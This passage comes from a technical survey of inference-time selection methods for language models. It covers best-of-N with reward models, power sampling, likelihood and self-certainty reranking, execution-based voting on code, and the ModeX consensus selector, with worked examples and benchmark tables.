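| Score only (OASST) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

In the middle row, choosing the most typical solution did better than using the reward model on all three sets, even though the typicality rule had no information about which solutions were right. Adding the reward score to this rule made results worse on two of the sets and improved them by about a point on GSM8K.

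The penalty partly depends on the reward model because it uses that model's activations. When the team replaced these with the outputs of a random network, the penalty alone reached only 72.9% on GSM8K at 512 samples. The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the results on the other two sets also test how well the measure of strangeness transfers. However, these results all come from one weak reward model, and a stronger model's score would add more.

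### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-N depends on how performance is measured. Huang and colleagues' lower bound uses expected reward, which a rare output of enormous value can greatly affect. In chat or creative writing, nobody observes such a value; people compare two replies and say which they prefer. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the probability that the chosen output beats an ordinary sample, with ties counting half. They also measure the reward model's error by pairwise comparison, as the share $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of pairs of ordinary outputs that it ranks incorrectly.

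Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule can do much worse. Huang and colleagues had already shown that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as in all the mathematics results above. Sriraman and Block interpret those experiments as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer samples.

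Best-of-N can still over-optimise when error is defined pairwise, because the bound on regret still contains a term of about $N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The scorer with rare glitches misjudges one pair in 1,000, so the guarantee again fails at around 1,000 samples. Good results therefore depend on finding the $N$ at which performance peaks. This requires questions with known answers, and the best $N$ can differ from one prompt to the next.

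Sriraman and Block propose a simple way to avoid this, which is to pick an output at random from the top $1/M$ of the pool instead of taking the top one, with $M$ fixed as the pool grows. With $M = 20$, that means picking from the best 50 of 1,000 outputs or the best 500 of 10,000. The regret from the scorer's errors is then about $M \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, whatever the size of the pool. With the scorer that has rare glitches, the rule picks a glitched output about 2% of the time in any large pool, and expected quality stays at about 2.0. The expected quality of best-of-N is slightly higher at 100 samples but falls to zero by 10,000. Among the ten solutions to the multiples problem, the top half contains all four correct ones, so $M = 2$ gives the right answer 80% of the time. Because $M$ must be tuned, Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain more common where a stable result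 at large $N$ isn't needed.

A scorer that ranked outputs perfectly would remove the problem, because more samples could then only help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that such a scorer is optimal for best-of-N. It also shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because the model learns very slowly when the scores are too close together.

Imperfect accuracy is harder to interpret. The scorer with rare glitches ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly, and no ordinary benchmark would flag it. Accuracy also depends on which models' outputs the benchmark contains. In one experiment in the same paper, a reward model trained on other models' outputs correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that source, but only 58.7% of pairs from the model it was meant to judge. A reward model trained on that model's own outputs scored 63.0% and 66.0% respectively, so a benchmark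 built from other models' outputs would have favoured the reward model that was less accurate on the model being judged.

Some reward models seem to stay accurate at large $N$. On a GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM's highest score for any wrong solution was below its highest score for a right one, so a large enough pool would always give the right answer. They concede that pessimism may be too conservative in such cases. Recent reward models don't always stay accurate, though. Yu, Wu and Block tested two small ones from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and both showed the same rise and fall in accuracy as OASST but were less accurate.

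Reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge may be more robust. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) report that their reward model was 10.1 points more accurate on a benchmark of paired responses than a conventional scorer built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Part of its training data came from its own judgements on unlabelled pairs, which the team cleaned up by taking a majority vote over several runs. But the benchmark doesn't test how well the reward model would do when choosing among thousands of samples.

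A scorer that avoids over-optimisation does not necessarily beat a vote. Huang and colleagues got large gains with ArmoRM at 8,192 samples, but the same scorer did worse than the plain vote on MATH500 in Rakhsha and colleagues' comparison.

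## Choosing by the model's own probability

A selector doesn't need a reward model if it scores texts by the generator's own probabilities. Likelihood reranking scores a finished pool of texts this way. Power sampling, a newer method, is meant to make the generator produce more probable texts as it generates them.

### Sharpening whole texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing each complete text in proportion to its original probability raised to a power $\alpha$ above 1:

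$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable whole text.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, $1/T$, but it does so one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. The model has a 0.4 probability of starting with a plan and a 0.6 probability of starting with a guess. It answers 4 in 95% of cases after planning and in 55% after guessing.

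| Text | Plain sampling | Low temperature, $T = 0.25$ | Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Right answer in total | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Low temperature favours guessing because guessing is the more probable first step, but the power distribution favours planning because nearly all of planning's probability goes to one text, while guessing's is split between two. In general, the power distribution favours openings with a few very probable continuations over openings with many improbable ones.

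Drawing exactly from the power distribution would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Replace the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$, where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$.
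4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then add the next block.

For an answer of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, this means generating nearly nine times as many tokens as the answer contains.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. During training, GRPO generates several answers to each problem, checks them against the known solution, and makes the better ones more probable. Their GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks. GPQA is a set of science questions, and here the name refers to the 198 that are hardest to answer by searching.

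| Model | Task | Plain | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
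| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models had not trained on. Its large lead on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is mostly due to poor GRPO training, which left that model worse at programming than before and hardly improved its mathematics. In most of the results, low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the gain from power sampling.

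Power sampling also kept the answers more varied than GRPO did. When Ji and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, 83% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 63% for their power sampler and 58% for low-temperature sampling.

Near-parity with GRPO suggests that much of the benefit of this training comes from making the model more likely to give good answers it could already write. It doesn't show that the model's own probability is a better selector than a reward model. Testing that would require both to choose from the same pool of answers, whereas GRPO changes the model that generates them.

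### A search for probable texts

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that the gains don't come from the power distribution, because the samplers don't reach it with a realistic amount of computation. Metropolis–Hastings would reach it eventually, but two versions of a block often differ in log-probability by tens of units. At $\alpha = 4$, a deficit of 10 units multiplies the acceptance ratio by $e^{-40}$. The correction for how the sampler proposes new versions makes little difference. The algorithm therefore accepts improvements, rejects almost everything else, and gets stuck.

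Ji and colleagues' sampler is about ten times faster, but it has a similar problem. For each promising next token, it generates several continuations and averages their probabilities raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. A single lucky continuation can dominate this average. At $\alpha = 4$, a continuation with a log-probability of −100 counts about ten trillion times as much as one with a log-probability of −110.

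Power-SMC, which Azizi and colleagues introduced in 2026, writes many texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and occasionally replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts. Within 64 tokens, the weights had become so uneven that the 64 texts were equivalent to only about eight, and the finished texts had six distinct beginnings among them. Changing $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 barely affected how probable the results were, which is what $\alpha$ is supposed to control.

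If the samplers work as searches for probable texts, a plain search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried likelihood reranking on pools drawn at temperature 0.25. They also tried a pruning search that, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable of 16 unfinished texts and copies them to refill the pool.

To test the power distribution itself, they trained models to match it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model has a known optimum, proportional to $p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward is

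$$r(y) = \beta(\alpha - 1) \log p(y \mid x)$$

then the optimum is proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) develops the same connection. So the power distribution is what training against a reward model would produce if the reward model were the generator's own log-probability.

All figures in the table are percentages of questions answered correctly, with $\alpha = 4$.

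| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Reranking, mean log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
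| Reranking, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Pruning search | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | failed | failed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500 with the base model, Power-SMC gained 31.6 points over plain sampling. Low temperature alone accounted for 24.1 of those points, and reranking by mean log-probability added another 4.1. The pruning search came within 0.6 points of Power-SMC, which supports the view that Power-SMC is effectively a search.

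On GPQA, Power-SMC beat low temperature by less than a percentage point with both Qwen models and lost to it with Phi-3.5-mini. The pruning search did worse than low temperature with all three models. With 198 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The main evidence for the power distribution comes from the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With this model, the power distribution had the best score on both sets, and its lead over low temperature on GPQA, about six points, was the largest on that set. Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the distribution closely helps only when the model is already well suited to the task.

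*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports more favourable results. It trains a model on its own outputs to move it towards the power distribution. A single answer from the trained model then beats published power sampling with 64 candidates by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 3.5 on GSM8K. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the exponent these models learned was between 1.19 and 2.02, far below 4. Talwar and colleagues also found benefits from mild sharpening. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a large set of samples contained a right answer more often than a set from the original model, while stronger sharpening reduced coverage.

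### Why exact sharpening favours short texts

The failed runs in the table ended in very short, degenerate outputs because Qwen2.5-7B-Base learned the power distribution too well. Short texts tend to have higher total probability, which is also why a translation model's most probable output can be empty. Plain sampling still produces long texts because there are so many of them.

Suppose a model writes a particular four-word reply with probability 0.001 and divides the rest equally among a million full solutions. Each solution then has a probability of about one in a million. At $\alpha = 2$, the short reply's weight is $0.001^2$, or one in a million, and the solutions' weights add up to about $10^6 \times (10^{-6})^2$, also one in a million. The short reply's share has risen from 0.1% to about half. At $\alpha = 4$, its weight is about a million times that of all the solutions combined.

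Low temperature has the opposite effect here. If the model chooses between the short reply and a full solution at the first token, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, low temperature makes the short reply even rarer. The preference for a few probable continuations helped the planner in the toy example, but it causes the problem in this one.

Karan and Du's outputs on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600, and they describe this length as a natural result of the method. Talwar and colleagues' analysis suggests instead that the practical samplers keep a normal length because they miss their target distribution. The model that was trained successfully had already learned to write complete replies to instructions, which probably protected it.

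Reranking has the same bias in a weaker form, because it can only choose among texts that the generator wrote. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, choosing by total log-probability scored slightly below a single low-temperature sample, while choosing by mean log-probability gained four points. With Phi-3.5-mini, the two rules scored almost the same. The mean isn't reliable either, since both rules picked a wrong answer from the invented pool of ten solutions to the multiples problem.

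### Likelihood and confidence as selectors

Ji and colleagues tested likelihood reranking against majority vote. They gave reranking 32 samples and the vote only 16.

| Model | Question set | Low temperature, one sample | Likelihood reranking | Majority vote | Ji and colleagues' power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0% | 68.4% | 78.9% | 75.8% |
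| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.6% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 30.3% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 35.3% | 34.3% | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 43.0% | 33.8% | 33.3% | 36.4% |

In mathematics, the vote beat reranking on all three models, by more than ten points in one case. Reranking picks the highest-scored text and ignores how many others reach the same answer. On GPQA, the two rules were close except with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reranking did no better than a single low-temperature sample in four of the six rows.

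Several newer selectors look at the model's confidence instead of the probability of the tokens it happened to write. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each next-token distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

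Here $n$ is the length of the output and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model writes one with probability 0.7. If the other three have probability 0.1 each, that position contributes 0.43. If they have probabilities 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it contributes 1.32, because two of them have almost no chance of being chosen. A likelihood score would treat both cases the same.

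On MATH problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B, correct solutions had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Mean log-probability didn't separate the two clearly, and it favoured outputs that never reached an answer. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a mistake in the first step also lowered self-certainty in the later steps, although those steps contained no further errors.

Kang and colleagues report that choosing by self-certainty, like choosing by a reward model, gives better outputs as the pool grows, and that it adds almost no computation. This doesn't imply that it is as accurate as choosing by a strong reward model. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, it was less accurate than majority vote with the same number of samples. A few wrong outputs with very high confidence can lead to a wrong choice, just as high-scoring errors can in best-of-N.

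Their remedy is a vote weighted by rank. The output ranked $r$ by confidence adds $(N - r + 1)^p$ votes to its answer, so $p = 0$ gives a plain majority vote and a very large $p$ selects the most confident output's answer. Ranks avoid the problem that weighted votes have with numerical scales. With mean log-probability as the confidence measure in the pool of ten solutions, $p = 1$ returns the right answer, 47, with 18.5 of 55 votes. At $p = 3$ the top-ranked solution alone adds 1,000 votes to its wrong answer, 48, which wins. Kang and colleagues found that rank voting with self-certainty consistently beat the plain vote on reasoning tasks.

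Self-certainty by itself did less well in tests on newer models. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to choose from pools of 32 or 64 outputs, with five models and six sets of tasks. In 15 of the 30 combinations, the chosen output was less accurate than a single sample. It did worst on agentic tasks, where it lowered accuracy for four of the five models.

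Their own selector is based on when the model was uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. A phase of uncertainty starts at a token in the top 1% by entropy and ends after two consecutive tokens in the bottom 80%. For each output, the selector computes the average position of these phases, weighted by length. It discards outputs whose average is far from the pool's mean, then chooses the remaining output with the earliest average. The idea is that in a good solution the model explores at the start and has settled by the end. The discarding step uses typicality as a filter, much as Best-of-Majority does.

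This rule beat a single sample in all 30 combinations, by 5.3 points on average. On tasks with short answers, it did about as well as majority vote overall. With QwQ-32B, it scored 56.0% on logic puzzles, compared with 48.0% for majority vote, and 83.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 80.0%, a difference of one problem. Unlike majority vote, it is also practical for programs and agent runs, whose outputs are hard to count as votes.

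*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) also compared entropy with likelihood for reranking. Entropy did better for all three models on all four task sets, but usually only slightly. On MATH500, the gains were 0.3 to 1.4 points. Where the paper's likelihood figures overlap with those of Ji and colleagues, they are identical, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about likelihood reranking.

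Meng and colleagues also tested a signal based on how deep in the network the model's prediction for each token settles. Among solutions to MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 17% for those whose predictions settled earliest to 41% for those whose predictions settled latest. But when they compared a right and a wrong solution, the right one settled later only slightly more often than chance. The signal is too weak to select solutions well by itself, but adding it to power sampling raised accuracy by about four points in the median case.

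Neither of these entropy studies included a reward model. The closest evidence comes from TrajSelector, the small scorer that used the generator's internal activations and beat the vote, but it was trained on solutions marked right and wrong. The activations evidently contain information about correctness that a vote misses, though extracting it may require training.

### When more sharpening helps

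Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive an exact condition for when raising $\alpha$ makes a right answer more likely. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the probability that a text drawn from the power distribution for one question is right. Differentiating the definition of the power distribution gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(\text{correctness}, \log p(y \mid x)\big) = P(1 - P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

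where $\delta(\alpha)$ is the average log-probability of right texts minus that of wrong texts, both under the current power distribution. Sharpening helps while right texts are more probable on average. The factor $P(1 - P)$ means that it has little effect on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

The sign of $\delta$ can change as $\alpha$ increases, so mild sharpening can help on a question where strong sharpening hurts. For very large $\alpha$, $\delta$ approaches the difference between the log-probabilities of the most probable right text and the most probable wrong text.

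An invented example shows both effects. Three solutions, each with probability 0.12, reach the right answer. One wrong solution has probability 0.22, and the remaining 0.42 is spread evenly over 4,200 other solutions, each with a different wrong answer.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| 1.4 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
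| 2 | 47% | 53% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 21% | 79% | under 0.1% |

Mild sharpening suppresses the scattered errors, but stronger sharpening favours the single most probable text, which is wrong. At $\alpha = 2$, one sample is more likely to be right than before sharpening, yet a majority vote over many samples returns the wrong answer. The vote over unsharpened samples was right because it added the probabilities of three correct solutions. Raising each probability to a power before adding shrinks their total relative to the wrong text.

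This conflict also appears in practice. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced the ordinary samples in an eight-sample vote with power samples at $\alpha = 4$. Across three models and three question sets, accuracy fell in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the total probability of right answers but reduced their lead over the strongest wrong answer. Coverage can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how often samples are right, not on whether the wrong ones agree.

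The same exponent also affects some questions far more than others. Sharpening multiplies the odds between two texts by $e^{(\alpha - 1)\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their log-probabilities. At $\alpha = 4$, a difference of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5, and a difference of 5 changes them by a factor of more than three million. Yang and colleagues therefore replace a text's log-probability with its rank among the samples for the same question, and stop increasing the weight near the top ranks. In their tests, voting with these weights reversed the losses and outperformed standard voting.

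Xiao and colleagues tried five values of the exponent $\alpha$ on 20 MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some questions had their best results at $\alpha = 2$, and one had its best only at $\alpha = 16$. On average, the usual setting of 4 fell 17 percentage points short of each question's best result, and a setting of 2 fell 13 points short. Part of these shortfalls must be noise, because the best of five estimates is partly luck.

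Since the right answer isn't known in advance, their method estimates from the samples whether to raise or lower $\alpha$. It raises $\alpha$ if answers with more votes also tend to have higher log-probability, and lowers it if they tend to have lower log-probability. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method reached 81.4%, compared with 74.8% for a fixed $\alpha$ of 4. But it ends with a majority vote, and a plain majority vote already reached 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' test of the same model, so most of the improvement may come from voting. The adjustment also assumes that common answers tend to be right. When the most common answer is wrong and also the most probable, the method raises $\alpha$ and makes the error more common.

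Models already trained with reinforcement learning gain less from these methods. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, Ji and colleagues found that likelihood reranking scored 49.2% on MATH500, the same as plain sampling. Low temperature reduced accuracy to 41.2%, and their power sampler reached 50.2%, only one point above plain sampling.

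## Summaries, code and designs: choosing the most central output

Two summaries of the same article, like two translations, almost never match exactly, so a selector has to compare them by similarity, as MBR does. Two programs for the same task also usually differ, in their variable names or in their whole approach. But a computer can run the programs and compare their results, which makes exact matching partly possible.

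### Programs that behave alike

Suppose a model writes three programs to find the largest number in a list. Program A sorts the list and returns the last item. Program B goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far, starting with the first item. Program C does the same as B but starts with 0.

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [4] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
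| [−5, −2] | −2 | −2 | 0 |

B and C have almost identical code, and A's looks different from both. But A and B give the same output on every input, so they form a group of two, while C is alone because it is wrong for lists of negative numbers. Voting by behaviour therefore picks A or B, and nobody needs to know the right outputs in advance. The inputs do have to reveal the error in C, since with only the first two lists, all three programs would fall into one group.

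DeepMind's AlphaCode used this idea in programming contests, with a limit of ten submissions per problem. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded the more than 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement. A separate model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs. Submitting one program from each group, largest group first, worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. With 100,000 samples per problem, the largest model solved 27.7% of the test problems without grouping and 29.6% with it, though a perfect selector would have solved far more. Some of the gain from grouping may come simply from not submitting the same program several times in different wordings.

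Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, studied the harder case of a single submission. They used MBR with a loss based on behaviour:

$$\ell(p_i, p_j) = \max_{t} \mathbf{1}[p_i(t) \neq p_j(t)]$$

The loss is 0 if programs $p_i$ and $p_j$ give the same output on every test input $t$, and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes matches no other. The program with the smallest total loss is therefore one from the largest group of programs with matching outputs. On Spider, a set of questions to turn into database queries, choosing this program raised accuracy from 48.5% for a single sample to 63.6%, with 25 samples from OpenAI's Codex model and one test input per problem. It also beat both forms of likelihood reranking. Reranking by mean log-probability got worse as the number of samples grew, because it favoured programs with needless repetition.

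*CoSPlay* (2026) argues that more test inputs make accidental agreement between wrong programs less likely. Suppose two wrong programs have an 80% chance of giving the same output on each random input, independently of the other inputs. The chance that they agree on all of 20 inputs is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, while correct programs agree on all 20. The argument doesn't cover programs that share a misreading of the task, since they agree on every input.

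The vote also has to handle crashes carefully. If we add an empty list to the test inputs above, A and B crash and C returns 0. A strict vote, which excludes every program that crashes on any input, would then leave only C, which is wrong. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) measured this effect in *Semantic Voting*, using pools of 50 programs from three Gemini models on two sets of short Python tasks. The strict vote solved between 39% and 77% of the tasks, depending on the model and its settings. Taking the first program with valid syntax solved more than 90%, as did each of three rules that used programs with some crashes. Those three rules differed from each other by only one or two points.

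The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice among those three rules. On pools from Gemini 3 Flash, the rules reached about 86% with only the examples in the task description, and about 97% when a language model listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and then wrote several of each.

However, even a good vote by behaviour gained little on these tasks over taking any valid program. On MBPP+, the larger of the two sets, all three rules scored within two points of taking the first valid program, and sometimes below it. The largest group usually contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, so there was rarely a real choice to make.

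Harder problems leave more room. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tested a vote with partial credit on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Each program $c_i$ gets a point for every other program that gives the same output on an input:

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k} \mathbf{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}]$$

Here $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $i$ on input $k$. Two correct programs that differ on one unusual input can still count as agreeing on the rest. With 64 samples from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the vote solved 41.2% of the problems, compared with 30.8% for a single sample and 48.9% for an oracle. The vote therefore closed more than half of the gap between a single sample and the oracle, although the standard errors are about three or four percentage points. The team used the benchmark's own test inputs, so the gain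 might be smaller for someone who has to generate inputs.

Launer and colleagues also trained the model to agree with its own vote. A single sample then solved up to 36.9% of the problems, but the oracle's figure fell to 45.0%. The training seems to have given single samples the benefit of voting without teaching the model to solve new problems.

A group's size is also a rough measure of confidence. The method in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns no program unless the largest group makes up at least a set share of the pool.

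### ModeX: the centre of the main group of texts

A computer can't run a summary as it can run code, so similarity between summaries has to be measured from their text. The three-step selector in *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compares their words.

1. **Measure word overlap.** For each pair of outputs, the software compares their sets of single words, word pairs and three-word sequences. For each kind, it divides the number of items in both texts by the number in at least one. The sum of the three fractions is the similarity $A_{ij}$, which lies between 0 and 3.

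2. **Split off the outsiders.** The software treats the texts as points in a network, with $A_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between two of them, and looks for the best place to cut the network in two. It gives each text a number $f_i$ such that strongly linked texts get similar numbers:

$$f = \arg\min_{\sum_i f_i = 0,\; \|f\| = 1} \; \sum_{i<j} A_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

Texts with negative numbers go to one side and the rest to the other. The software then checks whether the two sides, $V_1$ and $V_2$, are really separate, by computing the conductance of the cut:

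$$\phi = \frac{\sum_{i \in V_1} \sum_{j \in V_2} A_{ij}}{\min(\text{vol}(V_1), \text{vol}(V_2))}$$

The volume of a side is the total link strength of its texts. If $\phi$ is below 0.8, the software keeps the side with more texts and tries to split it again. Otherwise it stops.

3. **Return the centre.** From the remaining group, the selector returns the text with the highest total similarity to the others.

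Suppose a model writes five summaries of a report on a trial. Summaries A, B and C are mostly about the verdict, and D and E are mostly about the defendant's past. The similarities are 1.8 for A and B, 1.5 for A and C, 1.2 for B and C, 1.5 for D and E, and 0.2 for every other pair. The best cut separates A, B and C from D and E, crossing six weak links with a total strength of 1.2. D and E each have a total link strength of $1.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 2.1$, so their side, the smaller one, has a volume of 4.2. The conductance is $1.2 / 4.2 \approx 0.29$, and the software keeps A, B and C. Any further cut would sever all the links of a single text, for a conductance of 1, so the splitting stops. Within this group, A has a total similarity of 3.3, B of 3.0 and C of 2.7, so the selector returns A.

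Plain MBR skips the second step. Choi and Li include it to keep the selector from returning an incoherent compromise between two groups.

The ModeX tests used 300 news articles, 164 programming tasks and 300 competition mathematics problems, with 16 outputs for each. A faster version, ModeX-Lite, makes one split of the unfinished texts every 100 tokens and continues only those in the main group. For summaries, the table gives ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for the words shared with a reference summary. The other rows give the percentage of correct outputs.

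| Generator | Task | One output | ModeX | ModeX-Lite | Language model as judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries | 33.0 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 34.0 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 69.9 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 65.2 | not tested |
| CodeLlama-7B | Code | 18.3 | 32.3 | 29.9 | 7.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 71.0 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 82.0 |
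| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 38.8 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 38.7 | 63.0 |

Both versions beat a single output in every row. Compared with reward models, ModeX was slightly ahead on summaries but behind on mathematics, by 4 points with Qwen and nearly 14 with Llama. The reward model used for mathematics was built for that subject.

ModeX's lead on summaries is also weak evidence that its summaries are better. ROUGE counts shared words and ModeX selects by shared words, so the comparison has the same metric bias as in translation. No human compared the ModeX summaries with the reward model's choices.

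Choi and Li didn't compare ModeX with a simple vote on mathematics, although the final answers could have been counted. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* reports such a comparison for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, in which the vote scored 52.8% and ModeX 33.3%. The solution with the most typical wording evidently doesn't always contain the most common answer, so it is safer to count answers when that is possible.

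### Why choose a member instead of an average

There is no obvious way to average a pool of texts, which is a reason to look for the most typical output by searching the pool for a central member instead. Software can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists, but the result is another list of numbers with no text attached.

Robot movements can be averaged, but the average can be dangerous. Suppose a robot arm has to pass an obstacle that extends 4 cm to either side of the straight path. Three of the proposed movements pass it on the left, at 9, 10 and 11 cm, and two pass it on the right at 10 cm. The average passes 2 cm to the left and hits the obstacle. The medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others, is one of the proposed movements, so it avoids the obstacle. For all five movements, the medoid is the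 one at 9 cm on the left, because the two on the right shift it slightly inwards. For the larger group alone, it is the one at 10 cm.

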